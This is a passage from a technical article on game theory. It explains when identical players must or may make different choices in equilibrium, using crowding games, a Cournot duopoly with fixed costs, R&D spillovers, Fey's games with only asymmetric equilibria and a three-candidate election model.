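| **Each of the two who choose B** | 3 + 3 × 1/4 = 3.75 | 1 + 3 × 3/4 = 3.25 |
| **Each of the three who mix** | 3 + 2 × 1/4 = 3.5 | 2 + 2 × 3/4 = 3.5 |

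A player on either A or B would meet more people by switching to the other option. Players who mix expect to meet the same number on both, so nobody gains by deviating.

The players who mix have the highest cost, 3.5, compared with 2.75 for those on A and 3.25 for those on B. A mixing player who goes to A is certain to meet the three players who always choose A, but they meet that mixing player only a quarter of the time. The 4–4 split is also an asymmetric equilibrium, but all players have the same cost. That cost is 3, compared with 3.5 when everyone mixes at 1/2.

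### Why there are at most three groups

The three mixing players all use the probability 1/4, and they have to. A player who mixes must be indifferent between A and B, so if i and j both mix,

D + (a + b)pⱼ = 0 and D + (a + b)pᵢ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (a + b)(pⱼ − pᵢ) = 0. In the crowding game a + b is −2, so pᵢ = pⱼ. Players of one type can therefore form at most three groups: those who always choose A, those who always choose B, and those who mix with one common probability.

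With several types, each type can have its own three groups and its own mixing probability. Each extra person choosing an option also doesn't have to lower its payoff by the same amount. It is enough that whenever player j moves from B to A, A becomes less attractive to player i relative to B.

The result makes it possible to list every equilibrium of the crowding game. Suppose l players always choose A, m always choose B, and the other k mix. A mixing player expects l + (k − 1)p others on A and m + (k − 1)(1 − p) on B. These are equal when

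p = 1/2 + (m − l) / (2(k − 1)).

This is a probability strictly between 0 and 1 when l and m are both at most 3. Each can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives sixteen patterns, and the 4–4 split is the seventeenth. Assigning the eight players to these patterns in every possible way gives 3,307 equilibria. Only one is symmetric, with all eight players choosing each option with probability 1/2.

Soeiro's 2012 thesis gives a more general formula, for tourists choosing between a beach resort and a mountain resort when one may be better than the other. If A is better than B by less than 1, the 4–4 split remains an equilibrium. Once A's advantage passes 1, a fifth player chooses A in the pure equilibrium, and each further increase of 2 adds another. All eight choose A once its advantage reaches 7, which is enough to make up for the crowding from seven others.

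Crowding among customers can also make identical sellers act differently. In a 2023 paper, Soeiro and Alberto Pinto model two identical firms that set prices for the same product before identical consumers who dislike crowding choose between them. Both firms make a profit in every pure price equilibrium, and in some they charge different prices. Soeiro finds that when tourists like company, either one resort gets all the customers or neither makes a profit.

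### Three ways to treat other people

The same subtraction limits how differently players can treat others with different labels. *Discrimination in Heterogeneous Games* (Laruelle and Rocha, 2022) studies a game in which two people drawn at random from a population each choose to cooperate or defect. Each sees the other's label, such as a colour, but doesn't know their own. The labels don't affect payoffs.

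A player can still learn a little about their own label from the opponent's. If the opponent is green, one green person is already accounted for, so the player is slightly less likely to be green. This affects how the player can expect the opponent to behave if people treat green opponents differently from others.

When players do better by choosing different actions, in some equilibria they treat some labels differently, dividing them into at most three groups. They always cooperate with one group, never cooperate with another, and cooperate with the third with a common probability. When players do better by matching, they treat all labels alike in every symmetric equilibrium.

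The limit of three follows from the fact that a probability is 0, 1 or something in between, so it would apply equally to players with perfect memories. Laruelle and Rocha connect the limit to psychological evidence that people can hold about three items in working memory, but their proof doesn't support this connection.

### More than two options

Soeiro and Pinto, who supervised the 2017 thesis, extended the three-group result to any number of options in a 2022 article. They assume that each companion adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which can depend on the option and on the companion's type, and that people on other options have no effect. With two options, the second assumption isn't a restriction, because anyone who isn't on the same option must be on the other. With three, it excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses rock cares whether the opponent chose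 paper or scissors.

Their result concerns two equals who use the same set of options, each with positive probability. Take any option in the set, and let x be the value of a companion of their type there. If V is what the option pays apart from the effect these two have on each other, then

uᵢ = V + x·pⱼ and uⱼ = V + x·pᵢ

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the players' average payoffs, and pᵢ and pⱼ are their probabilities of choosing this option. Subtracting gives pⱼ − pᵢ = (uᵢ − uⱼ)/x. Each player's probabilities add up to 1, so these differences must add up to zero over all the options in the set. With three options, where a companion is worth a, b and c respectively, this means

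(uᵢ − uⱼ)(1/a + 1/b + 1/c) = 0.

If the sum of the reciprocals is not zero, the two players have equal payoffs and therefore identical probabilities. Soeiro states the condition with products instead of reciprocals, which also covers options where having company doesn't affect a player's payoff. The probabilities are still identical if there is one such option, but with two, identical players may split their probability between those two options differently.

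If players prefer fewer others at every option, all the reciprocals are negative, so they cannot add up to zero. Three options have seven non-empty subsets, so one type can have at most seven groups.

When company is welcome everywhere, there is only one group, even if players may use different sets of options. Suppose i earns at least as much as j. On any option that i uses, j could get V + x·pᵢ, which in equilibrium is at most uⱼ. Since uⱼ is at most uᵢ, which equals V + x·pⱼ, pᵢ ≤ pⱼ. This holds for every option i uses, and i's probabilities on those options add up to 1, so j's probabilities must be the same.

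Identical players can differ more freely in equilibrium when others choosing the same option raise a player's payoff on some options and lower it on others. Suppose each such player adds 2 on A, adds 2 on B and subtracts 1 on C. The reciprocals of these effects, 1/2, 1/2 and −1, add up to zero. Choosing C also brings a bonus of 7. Let each of the eight players choose A with probability q, B with probability q, and C with probability 1 − 2q, where q can differ between players. If the other seven players' values of q add up to Q, then the expected payoff is 2Q from A or B, and 7 − (7 − 2Q) = 2Q from C. Every player is indifferent among the three options, so the eight can use eight different strategies in equilibrium.

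This depends on a coincidence. If the bonus is anything other than 7, no equilibrium has even one player who uses all three options.

### When the mix of types matters

In some games, players care about the proportion of each type among the players who choose the same option. For example, a baker wants to be near many millers, who sell flour, and few rival bakers, while a miller wants to be near many bakers and few other millers. *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) studies games of this kind with any number of types and options. In one version, a player's payoff is the number of players of other types at the same option, divided by the number of players of the player's own type there, including the player.

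In their example, eight bakers and ten millers choose between two locations. Five bakers and seven millers start in the first location, and three of each start in the second. A miller in the first location earns 5/7 but would earn 3/4 in the second, so one moves. Nobody else then wants to switch, so the result is a pure equilibrium. Both types are split between the locations, and bakers earn 6/5 in the first and 4/3 in the second. A baker who moved from the first location to the second would earn only 1, because the second would then have four bakers and four millers.

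But a baker could also have moved first, since a baker in the second location earns 1 and would earn 7/6 in the first. That move makes the first location more attractive to millers, and a miller's move makes it more attractive to bakers again. If bakers and millers keep taking turns, all six people in the second location end up in the first. This is also an equilibrium, and in it identical players make the same choice.

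Alimi and colleagues prove that every sequence of such moves ends. If the people in each location form a queue, we can count the possible patterns of bakers and millers in it, then multiply the counts for the two locations.

| | First location | Second location | Product of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 5 bakers, 7 millers | 3 bakers, 3 millers | 15,840 |
| **After one miller moves** | 5 bakers, 6 millers | 3 bakers, 4 millers | 16,170 |
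| **After one baker moves instead** | 6 bakers, 7 millers | 2 bakers, 3 millers | 17,160 |
| **Everyone in one location** | 8 bakers, 10 millers | Nobody | 43,758 |

A player who moves divides the count at the old location by 1 plus the old payoff and multiplies the count at the new location by 1 plus the new payoff. Any move that raises the player's payoff therefore raises the product of the counts. The first miller's move, for example, multiplies the product by (1 + 3/4) / (1 + 5/7), or 49/48. Since the product cannot rise forever, the players must eventually reach a pure equilibrium. The number of moves grows at most in proportion to n³ log q, for n players and q types, so following the moves is a fast way to find one.

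The proof still works if each player can use only certain locations. Two bakers with different permitted locations then have different types under the exchange test, even though they count as the same type in the payoffs. If two bakers have the same permitted locations and there are only two locations, the three-group limit also applies to them. A location always becomes less attractive to a baker when another baker arrives.

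The result also holds for games in which everyone prefers their own type, because each improving move then lowers the product. In one equilibrium of such a game, all the bakers choose one location and all the millers choose the other, so players of the same type make the same choice while the two types separate.

The argument fails if some players want to raise the ratio and others want to lower it. Soeiro gives the example of a cat chasing a mouse between two places. This game is a form of Matching Pennies, so it has no pure equilibrium.

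A chase can arise even when nobody likes company. In another of Soeiro's examples, a hermit avoids the crowd, the crowd avoids a politician, and the politician avoids the hermit. With two places to go, they have no pure equilibrium, for the same reason as the players in Ham's three-player game. Bakers and millers don't have this problem because each player treats everyone of another type alike. Soeiro proves that with two types and two options, a pure equilibrium always exists if both types like each other's company or both dislike it.

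## Two identical firms choosing output: when only unequal pure choices are stable

When players have only two options, a symmetric equilibrium may require them to randomise. A firm choosing its output can pick any amount, so two identical firms could both choose the same intermediate amount. Whether they do so in equilibrium depends on their costs.

Suppose two firms make the same product and choose their outputs simultaneously. The price is 10 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. If the rival makes q, a firm that makes x earns x(10 − x − q), which is highest at

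x = (10 − q)/2.

In equilibrium, each firm's output is a best reply to the other's, so x₁ = (10 − x₂)/2 and x₂ = (10 − x₁)/2. Subtracting gives x₁ − x₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2, which holds only if x₁ = x₂. Each firm therefore makes 10/3 and earns 100/9, or about 11.11. This is the only equilibrium.

### Adding a fixed cost

Now suppose a firm that produces anything must pay a fixed cost of 12, perhaps for a plant. The cost doesn't change the best positive output, but the firm must also compare producing that output with staying out. If its rival produces q, the firm's highest profit from producing is ((10 − q)/2)² − 12, which is negative when q is more than 10 − 2√12, or about 3.07.

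The best reply therefore falls from 5 to about 3.46 as the rival's output rises from 0 to 3.07, then drops to zero. In a symmetric pure equilibrium, the best reply would have to meet the diagonal. Here it is above the diagonal up to 3.07 and below it afterwards, so the two never meet. If each firm produced 10/3 as before, it would lose 0.89 and prefer to close.

The two pure equilibria are (5, 0) and (0, 5). The firm that produces earns 25 − 12 = 13. If the other firm entered, it would earn at most 6.25 before the fixed cost, so it would lose at least 5.75.

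The size of the fixed cost determines whether the firms must, can or cannot make the same pure choice:

| Fixed cost | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 6.25 | 10/3 each |
| Between 6.25 and 11.11 | 10/3 each, (5, 0) and (0, 5) |
| Between 11.11 and 25 | (5, 0) and (0, 5) |
| Above 25 | Neither firm produces |

Equal outputs can therefore still be an equilibrium when the best reply jumps. With a fixed cost of 8, the best reply crosses the diagonal at 10/3, before it drops to zero at a rival output of 4.34.

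### The symmetric mixed equilibrium

With a fixed cost of 12, the firms can still use the same strategy if they randomise. A firm's expected profit depends on its rival's output only through the average. The firm should produce if that average is below 3.07 and stay out if it is above. At exactly 3.07, producing 0 and producing 3.46 are equally good and better than any other output, so the firm is willing to randomise between them. For both firms to randomise, each must therefore average 3.07, which means producing 3.46 with probability 3.07/3.46, or about 0.89, and otherwise producing nothing.

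| Outcome | Probability | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce | 78.6% | −1.36 each |
| One produces | 20.1% | 10.64 for the producer, 0 for the other |
| Neither produces | 1.3% | 0 each |

Each firm's expected profit is zero, since it is indifferent between producing and staying out. There are no other mixed equilibria. If one firm's average output were below 3.07, the other would produce at least 3.46, and the first would stay out altogether.

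### Why the best reply has to jump down

If output has a finite maximum, the best reply to zero is at least zero and the best reply to the maximum is at most that maximum. The best-reply curve therefore starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal. It must also meet the diagonal if it jumps only upwards, because an upward jump cannot take it from above the diagonal to below.

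Amir and De Castro (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses*, prove a related result for two players whose best replies may differ. If each action is a single number, a pure equilibrium exists when one player's best reply is increasing and continuous and the other's has no downward jumps.

Amir, Garcia and Knauff (2010), in *Symmetry-breaking in two-player games via strategic substitutes and diagonal nonconcavity*, identify two broad classes of symmetric two-player games in which the best reply does skip the diagonal. These games always have pure equilibria, all of them asymmetric. Their actions are strategic substitutes, and their payoffs are not concave where the players' actions are equal.

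Non-concavity rules out the symmetric equilibria. Suppose that, with one player's action fixed, the other's payoff has a kink where the two actions are equal, and has a greater slope just above that point than just below it. Matching is a best reply only if the payoff does not fall just before the kink and does not rise just after it. The slope below the kink would then be at least as large as the slope above it, which contradicts the assumption. A player would therefore always do better by choosing slightly more or slightly less than the other.

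In the fixed-cost game, the non-concavity is at zero output. Profit drops from 0 to −12 as soon as a firm starts producing, then climbs back as output rises. When the rival produces 3.07, a firm earns the same profit from producing 0 or 3.46, and less from anything in between, including 3.07. The best reply therefore again drops from above the diagonal to below it.

Actions are strategic substitutes if one player's higher action reduces the other's gain from raising theirs, as when a rival's output lowers the price. This property ensures that a pure equilibrium exists even when there is no symmetric pure equilibrium. Without it, there might be no pure equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

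The existence proof reverses the order of one firm's actions, so that firm 1's action is how much it produces and firm 2's is how far it cuts back. The more firm 1 produces, the more firm 2 wants to cut back, and the more firm 2 cuts back, the more firm 1 wants to produce. Both best replies are now increasing, so by Tarski's fixed-point theorem they have a point in common even if they jump. In the fixed-cost game, the highest such point in this order is (5, 0) and the lowest is (0, 5).

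This method doesn't work for three firms that all compete with one another, because at least two would have to be measured in the same direction, and their replies to each other would still decrease. Knauff (2006), in *Strategic complementarity and endogenous heterogeneity in oligopolistic markets*, relaxes the conditions in another way. She finds cases with only asymmetric equilibria in which strategic substitutes need not hold for every combination of actions.

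### An innovator and an imitator

Amir and colleagues had in mind industries where firms make a long-term decision before competing for customers. A summary by ISEG (2010), the Lisbon school of economics where Garcia taught, lists capacity, quality and research and development (R&D) as examples of such decisions. Firms that choose different levels may compete less intensely afterwards.

Amir and Wooders's *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures* provides one of the models behind this work. In the model, know-how can leak only from the firm that does more R&D to the firm that does less. The paper shows that identical firms always choose different amounts of R&D, so one becomes an innovator and the other an imitator.

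A small example shows the kink. The price is again 10 minus total output and there is no fixed cost, but each unit costs 4 to make. Before choosing output, a firm can reduce its unit cost by x if it spends x² on R&D. With probability 1/2, the larger reduction leaks and both firms then have it. When the firms compete, a firm's output rises by 2/3 for every 1 that its own unit cost falls and drops by 1/3 for every 1 that its rival's falls. Its profit before R&D spending is the square of its output.

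Suppose both firms plan the same cost reduction, and one firm considers a slightly larger one. For each unit of extra reduction, that firm's output rises by 1/3 if the reduction leaks and lowers both firms' costs, and by 2/3 if it doesn't leak, for an average of 1/2.

If the firm instead chooses a slightly smaller reduction, it loses nothing half the time, because it receives the rival's know-how. Otherwise its output falls by 2/3 per unit, so the average loss is 1/3. A unit of R&D is therefore worth 50% more to a firm that is just ahead than to one that is just behind.

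When both firms reduce their costs by the same amount, each would gain from a slightly larger reduction if that amount is below 1.2, and from a slightly smaller one if it is above 0.75. Every amount meets at least one of these conditions, so no symmetric pure equilibrium exists. In equilibrium, the innovator reduces its cost by 1.28 and the imitator by 0.67. The innovator earns 4.76 after paying for its R&D, and the imitator earns 4.54.

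### When identical firms must choose the same output

*Equilibria in symmetric games* (Hefti, 2017) gives a simple test for the opposite case, where no asymmetric pure equilibrium exists. Suppose two firms have an asymmetric equilibrium (a, b). Since the firms are identical, (b, a) is also an equilibrium. The best reply to b is a, and the best reply to a is b, so the graph of the best reply passes through two points on a line with slope −1. If the best reply is smooth, the mean value theorem implies that its slope is −1 somewhere between them. So if the slope is always above −1, there is no asymmetric equilibrium.

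In the first duopoly, the slope of the best reply is −1/2 everywhere, so the firms have to produce the same amount. Hefti's theorem allows kinks in the best reply, and its slope condition applies only where both the rival's action and the reply are strictly inside the permitted range, but the best reply must be continuous. With the fixed cost of 12, the slope is still −1/2 or 0 wherever it is defined, and the asymmetric equilibria exist only because the best reply jumps.

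The test also works with more than two players. If two of them chose different actions, we could hold everyone else's actions fixed and apply the same argument to the pair. For each such pair, Hefti restates the condition as

Π₁₁ < Π₁₂

at any point where a small change in the player's own action has no effect on payoff. Here Π₁₁ is how fast the marginal payoff changes as the player's own action rises, and Π₁₂ is how fast it changes as the other player's action rises.

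For firms that choose output, this reduces to P′ < c″, where P′ is the slope of the price and c″ is the slope of marginal cost. Since P′ is negative, the condition holds if marginal cost is constant, rising, or falling more slowly than the price.

Now suppose marginal cost falls faster, starting at 6 and dropping by 1.2 per unit, and a firm can make up to 5 units. Profit is x(4 − q) − 0.4x², so the best reply is 5 − 1.25q, or zero if q is 4 or more. Both firms making 20/9 is an equilibrium, but so are (5, 0) and (0, 5). The slope of −1.25 is steep enough to add these unequal equilibria, but the equal one remains because the best reply has no jump.

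*Uniqueness and stability in symmetric games* (Hefti, 2013), an earlier version of the same work, shows that a sole symmetric equilibrium of this kind attracts players who start out alike and adjust alike. But the equal outcome is fragile. If the two firms start with slightly different outputs and each moves gradually towards its best reply, the difference grows and they end up at (5, 0) or (0, 5).

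Hefti's condition doesn't require best replies to move in one direction. In a contest, for example, two players spend x and y to win a prize worth V, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y + r), where r is a small positive number that leaves some chance that nobody wins. The first player's best reply is √(V(y + r)) − (y + r), which rises and then falls as y increases. Its slope, ½√(V/(y + r)) − 1, is always above −1 because the first term is positive, so identical contestants must spend the same amount in equilibrium.

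Firms that make two choices have more ways to differ. Hefti studies a model by Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro in which two firms each choose a price and the share of consumers to reach with advertising. One firm might advertise widely at a high price and sell mostly to people who haven't heard of its rival, while the other advertises little, charges less and wins the customers who know both firms. Hefti shows that this cannot happen if a firm always responds to extra advertising by its rival by cutting its own by less than the rival's increase. With linear demand, it also cannot happen if advertising costs rise with the cube, or a higher power, of the share of consumers reached, or if they rise with the square and the products are not very close substitutes.

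Whether unequal R&D is an equilibrium can also depend on research costs. *Endogenous Asymmetry and Cooperative R&D in Linear Duopoly with Spillovers* (2009) finds that, in a standard model, it is one only if research is productive enough compared with the benefits of imitation. Suppose there are no leaks in the example above and a reduction of x costs kx²/2, so a lower k means more productive research. The slope of the best reply is then −4/(9k − 8). At k = 2, as before, the slope is −0.4 and both firms reduce their costs by 1.71, so the leaks alone caused the earlier split between innovator and imitator. At k = 1.2 the slope is about −1.43, and in one equilibrium a firm eliminates its unit cost of 4 entirely while its rival reduces its own by only 2.86.

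### Firms that affect only their neighbours

Hefti's reduction to two players requires that those two can trade places while everyone else stays put. In a game that is only weakly symmetric, the players look alike but not every pair can trade places this way, so the reduction may not apply. Plan points out that such games can have asymmetric equilibria under conditions that would rule them out in a totally symmetric game.

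In the circular Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, player 2's action affects player 1, but player 1's doesn't affect player 2. The two-player game left after we fix player 3's action is therefore not symmetric, so swapping the strategies in an equilibrium may not produce another equilibrium. We then know only one end of the line with slope −1.

This can change the result even when the slope does not seem to be a problem. Suppose four firms have no costs and sell at a price of 10 minus their combined output. A firm's best reply has slope −1/2 in each rival's output, so in equilibrium each firm produces 2.

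If the firms are instead on a circle, and each firm's price is 10 minus its own output and the outputs of its two neighbours, the slope of a firm's best response in each neighbour's output is still −1/2. But outputs of 5, 0, 5, 0 are an equilibrium, because a firm's best output is 5 when both neighbours produce nothing and 0 when both produce 5. Alternating between any two non-negative outputs that add up to 5 is also an equilibrium. Opposite firms can trade places without changing the game, and they produce the same amount. Hefti's argument doesn't apply to adjacent firms because they can't trade places this way.

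### When higher choices encourage higher choices

Equal treatment is easier to guarantee if one player's higher action makes others want higher actions too. Economists call such games supermodular, or games with strategic complements. If a player chooses several actions at once, raising one must also not make raising another less worthwhile. Donald Topkis showed that a supermodular game has a largest and a smallest pure equilibrium. In the largest, every player's action is at least as high as in any other equilibrium.

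In 1990 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts observed that the largest and smallest equilibria of a supermodular game are symmetric if the game is totally symmetric. Plan extends the result to weakly symmetric games, where Hefti's argument can fail. Rearranging the players in the largest equilibrium so that player 1 takes player 2's place gives another equilibrium, in which player 2 uses player 1's old action. No equilibrium has a higher action for player 2 than the largest one, so player 2's original action was at least as high as player 1's. The same argument with the two players swapped shows the reverse, so their actions were equal.

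If the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, the largest and smallest equilibria are the same, so there are no others. Plan's circle of price-setting firms is an example. If a firm charges p and its neighbours charge m on average, its profit is p(1 − p + m), so its best price is (1 + m)/2. When all firms start at 0 and keep switching to their best replies, their prices rise to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and approach 1, the highest price allowed. If they start at 1, they stay there. So every firm charges 1 in the only equilibrium, even though swapping any two of the five firms would change the game.

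A game with several symmetric equilibria can also have asymmetric ones between the largest and smallest of them, unless the game is totally symmetric, each action is a single number, and complementarity is strict. Knauff finds that when actions have several dimensions, the scope for asymmetric equilibria is broader but still quite limited.

For example, two neighbouring shops can each stock cameras, film, both or neither. Stocking either product costs a shop 1/2 and brings in 1 if the other shop stocks the other product. In the largest equilibrium both shops stock both products and earn 1 each, and in the smallest they stock neither and earn nothing. In between, one shop can stock only cameras and the other only film, but each then earns 1/2, so both would prefer the largest equilibrium. Knauff shows that a symmetric equilibrium need not be better for everyone than an asymmetric one, but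 gives conditions under which it is.

### Plants that firms build only once

In the duopoly with a fixed cost of 12, an economist has to choose between a symmetric prediction in which both firms randomise and an asymmetric one that doesn't specify which firm will produce.

The mixed equilibrium is easiest to interpret when firms face the same kind of choice many times, because 0.89 can then describe how often a firm produces. This interpretation doesn't fit a firm that builds only one plant in its lifetime. In 1973, Harsanyi offered another, in which firms don't need to randomize. Suppose each firm's fixed cost differs from 12 by a tiny amount that only that firm knows. Each firm can then produce whenever its cost is among the lowest 89% or so of possible costs, and its rival, which can't observe that cost, faces the same uncertainty as before.

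In every case, at least one firm will regret its choice. If both firms have built, each would have preferred to stay out. If only one has, it would have preferred to produce 5 instead of 3.46, and if neither has, each would have preferred to be the only producer. None of these outcomes would last if firms could revise their choices. At (5, 0), neither firm wants to change, and small errors don't matter much because the outsider still prefers to stay out as long as the producer makes more than 3.07.

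The mixed equilibrium also depends on when the firms choose output. Suppose they first decide whether to build, then choose output after seeing who has built. If both build, each produces 10/3 and loses 0.89 after paying for its plant. If only one builds, it produces 5 and earns 13. The probability of building in the symmetric equilibrium rises from 0.89 to 0.936. In the asymmetric equilibria, one firm still produces 5 and the other nothing. The same happens if one firm builds first and the other sees it, except that the order of moves determines which firm produces.

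These are good reasons to expect one producer in a market where firms can observe each other and adjust. They are weaker if the firms choose only once, simultaneously and without contact. As in Chicken, each firm may choose its output from the equilibrium it prefers. If both therefore produce 5, the price is zero and each loses 12. This mistake is hard to undo. The plants are already paid for, so closing them would save nothing, and the two firms can go on producing 10/3 each until the plants need replacing.

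Another objection to the asymmetric prediction is that a theory of rational play should not depend on how we number the players, as Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued in 1988. Plan notes that their criterion selects only symmetric profiles in a game that looks the same to every player, which here leaves just the mixed equilibrium. This is persuasive as advice to a firm that knows only the rules, but as a prediction about an established industry it leaves out history, from which firms can usually tell which of them is already producing.

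However, asymmetric equilibria are not always more stable than symmetric ones. *Search Contests* (2026) analyses players who pay for each random draw and stop when a draw is good enough, with a prize for the best one submitted. With two players, the only equilibrium is symmetric. With three or more, there are also equilibria in which some passive players accept worse draws than the active players do. A passive player is indifferent among all acceptance standards below those of the active players. But if the active players occasionally submit a poor draw by mistake, the passive player does better with a higher standard, and the equilibrium breaks down. In the fixed-cost duopoly, by contrast, the firm that stays out would lose 5.75 by entering, so an occasional mistake by its rival gives it no reason to enter.

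The firms and their customers also prefer different equilibria. One firm earns 13 in the asymmetric equilibrium, while both earn zero on average in the mixed one. But the average price is about 3.86 when the firms randomise, compared with 5 when only one produces. The buyers' gain, which is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, averages 20.1 instead of 12.5. Buyers' gain and profits together average 20.1 in the mixed equilibrium and 25.5 in the asymmetric one, mainly because a single producer avoids the cost of a second plant.

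## Games with infinitely many actions and only asymmetric equilibria

Two identical firms that cannot choose the same output in a pure equilibrium can still randomise in the same way. But in some games with infinitely many actions, equilibria exist and identical players use different strategies in all of them, even when mixed strategies are allowed. Nash's theorem does not cover these games because it assumes finitely many actions. The fixed-point argument behind it also requires continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets, and each of these games lacks one or the other. Mark Fey published the first two examples in 2012, in *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria*.

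### When both players want exactly one of them to choose 1

Fey's second example is the simpler one. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and both receive the larger number, unless both choose 1, in which case both get 0.

If one player chooses 1 and the other chooses anything lower, both get 1, the highest payoff in the game, so this is an equilibrium. There are no other pure equilibria. If both numbers are below 1, either player would gain by switching to 1, and if both are 1, either would gain by choosing a positive number below 1.

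Now suppose that both players use the same mixed strategy, and let m be the probability that it gives to exactly 1.

- If m is positive, choosing 1 pays 1 − m, because the other player also chooses 1 with probability m. Choosing a slightly lower number z pays at least z, which is more than 1 − m when z is close enough to 1. So neither player would ever choose 1.
- If m is zero, choosing 1 pays exactly 1, and any lower number pays less. So both players would always choose 1.

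Each case contradicts its own assumption, so no symmetric equilibrium exists. Fey notes that the argument also works for more than two players if everyone receives the largest number chosen, except that everyone gets 0 when all choose 1.

A symmetric equilibrium exists if the players must choose from a finite list. If they can choose only multiples of 0.01, each player chooses 1 with probability 1/101 and 0.99 otherwise, and expects a payoff of about 0.990. With multiples of 0.001, each chooses 1 with probability 1/1001 and 0.999 otherwise. As the grid becomes finer, these strategies approach choosing 1 for certain and the expected payoffs approach 1, but if both players choose 1 for certain, they get 0.

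### A game that is almost pure conflict

In Fey's first game, two players again choose numbers from 0 to 1. The player with the higher number usually wins 1, and the other player loses 1. If the numbers are equal, both get 0. However, a player who chooses 1 loses to an opponent who chooses any number strictly between 0 and 1, and if one player chooses 1 and the other chooses 0, both get 1.

The payoffs therefore add up to zero everywhere except at (1, 0) and (0, 1). These two outcomes are equilibria because both players get the highest possible payoff.

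Fey rules out a symmetric equilibrium by again considering the probability that the common strategy gives to 1. If it is positive, 1 must be a best reply, but a number just below 1 does strictly better. If it is zero, the exceptional outcomes never occur and each player averages 0, so a player could do better by choosing a number just below 1, which would win almost every time.

Against any strategy, a player can get a payoff of nearly 1 by choosing a number below 1 but close enough to it. This number beats 1 and everything below itself, including 0. It loses only to numbers between itself and 1, and the player can make the probability of meeting one of those as low as they like. Each player must therefore get 1 in an equilibrium. Both get 1 only when one chooses 0 and the other chooses 1, and players who randomise independently cannot be sure of that. So (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only equilibria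 of any kind.

### Nearly symmetric equilibria

An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. In the 2011 version of the paper, Fey writes that both games have only asymmetric ε-equilibria. This is true of the first game for any ε below 1/2, but false of the second.

In the first game, if each player chooses 0 with probability a and 1 with probability m, the exceptional outcomes occur with probability 2am. All other outcomes cancel out on average, so each player's expected payoff is 2am, which is at most 1/2 because a + m ≤ 1. A player who deviates can get nearly 1, so the possible gain is always about 1/2 or more. It is exactly 1/2 when each player chooses 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each.

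If both players choose 1 − ε in the second game, each gets 1 − ε. The best deviation is to choose 1, which gives a payoff of 1. The gain is only ε, so this is a symmetric ε-equilibrium, however small ε is. For example, if players ignore gains of 0.01 or less, both can choose 0.99.

The second game is therefore a much weaker counterexample in practice. Its players can use the same strategy and have almost nothing to gain by switching, whereas in the first game each player could gain a lot by switching from any strategy they shared.

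### Why two players in pure conflict are different

Fey based the first game on an example that Jean Ville published in 1938. Removing the exception at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that 1 loses to 0 as well, makes the game zero-sum, and it then has no equilibrium, symmetric or asymmetric. Either player can still get nearly 1 against any strategy, so in an equilibrium both would have to get 1, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. At least one player always gets 0 or less and could gain about 1, so there is no approximate equilibrium for any ε below 1 either.

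A symmetric two-player zero-sum game therefore might not have an equilibrium, but Fey proves that if it has one, it has a symmetric one. The proof is a short argument about copying and doesn't assume continuity or compactness.

Suppose that in an equilibrium player 1 uses strategy s and gets v, while player 2 uses strategy t and gets −v. If player 1 switched to t, both would be using the same strategy, and by symmetry each would get 0. Player 1 can't gain by switching, so v is at least 0. Player 2 could likewise get 0 by switching to s, so −v is also at least 0. Hence v = 0.

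Since this is an equilibrium, player 2 cannot get more than 0 against s. The players are interchangeable, so player 1 cannot get more than 0 against s either. If both use s, each gets 0 and neither can do better, so (s, s) is an equilibrium.

*Nash equilibria of symmetric zero-sum games*, a LessWrong post, shows that a strategy belongs to some equilibrium of such a game exactly when its worst-case payoff is 0, and that if both players use the same such strategy, they are in equilibrium. No strategy in Ville's game meets this condition, because each one loses almost every time to some number.

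Fey's own proof uses the standard fact that, in two-player zero-sum games, players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. The result therefore extends to other two-player symmetric games with this property. Fey's first game lacks it because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equilibria but (1, 1) and (0, 0) are not.

### Three candidates in an election

The copying argument fails with more than two players. Xefteris (2015), in *Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria*, shows that zero-sum games of this size can have equilibria but no symmetric one. One example is the three-candidate Hotelling–Downs model, a standard election model in which candidates compete by choosing positions on a line. Xefteris concludes that such games are not "technical paradoxes", since economists and political scientists had been using one for years.

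A simple version shows how this can happen. Voters' positions are uniformly distributed on a line from 0 to 1, and each voter supports the nearest candidate. Candidates at the same position share their votes equally. The candidate with the most votes wins, a lottery settles ties, and candidates care only about their probability of winning. These probabilities add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

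Suppose one candidate stands at 0.6 and the other two stand at 0.4. The first gets 50% of the votes and wins, while the others get 25% each. Neither loser can win by moving:

| A loser moves to | Mover's votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Just left of 0.4 | Just under 40% | The candidate at 0.6, with 50% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 10% | The rival further from the mover (a tie at 0.5) |
| 0.6 | 25% | The candidate still at 0.4, with 50% |
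| Just right of 0.6 | Just under 40% | The candidate still at 0.4, with 50% |

So this is an asymmetric equilibrium. As the third row shows, a loser no longer gains by copying the winner, because the two then split the winner's votes and the third candidate wins the prize.

There is no symmetric equilibrium. If all three candidates used the same strategy, each would win with probability 1/3. Suppose one of them deviates by standing a tiny distance to the right of the centre. Let p be the probability that a given rival stands at the centre or to its left. Both rivals are then on the same side with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. When they are, the deviator takes about half of the votes or more and wins, because the rivals split the rest. The only exceptions occur when a rival is almost exactly at the centre but not on it, and their probability shrinks to zero as the deviator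 moves closer to the centre. The deviator therefore wins with a probability of nearly 1/2 or more, whatever the common strategy is. The gain is at least about 1/6, so there is no symmetric ε-equilibrium for any ε < 1/6.

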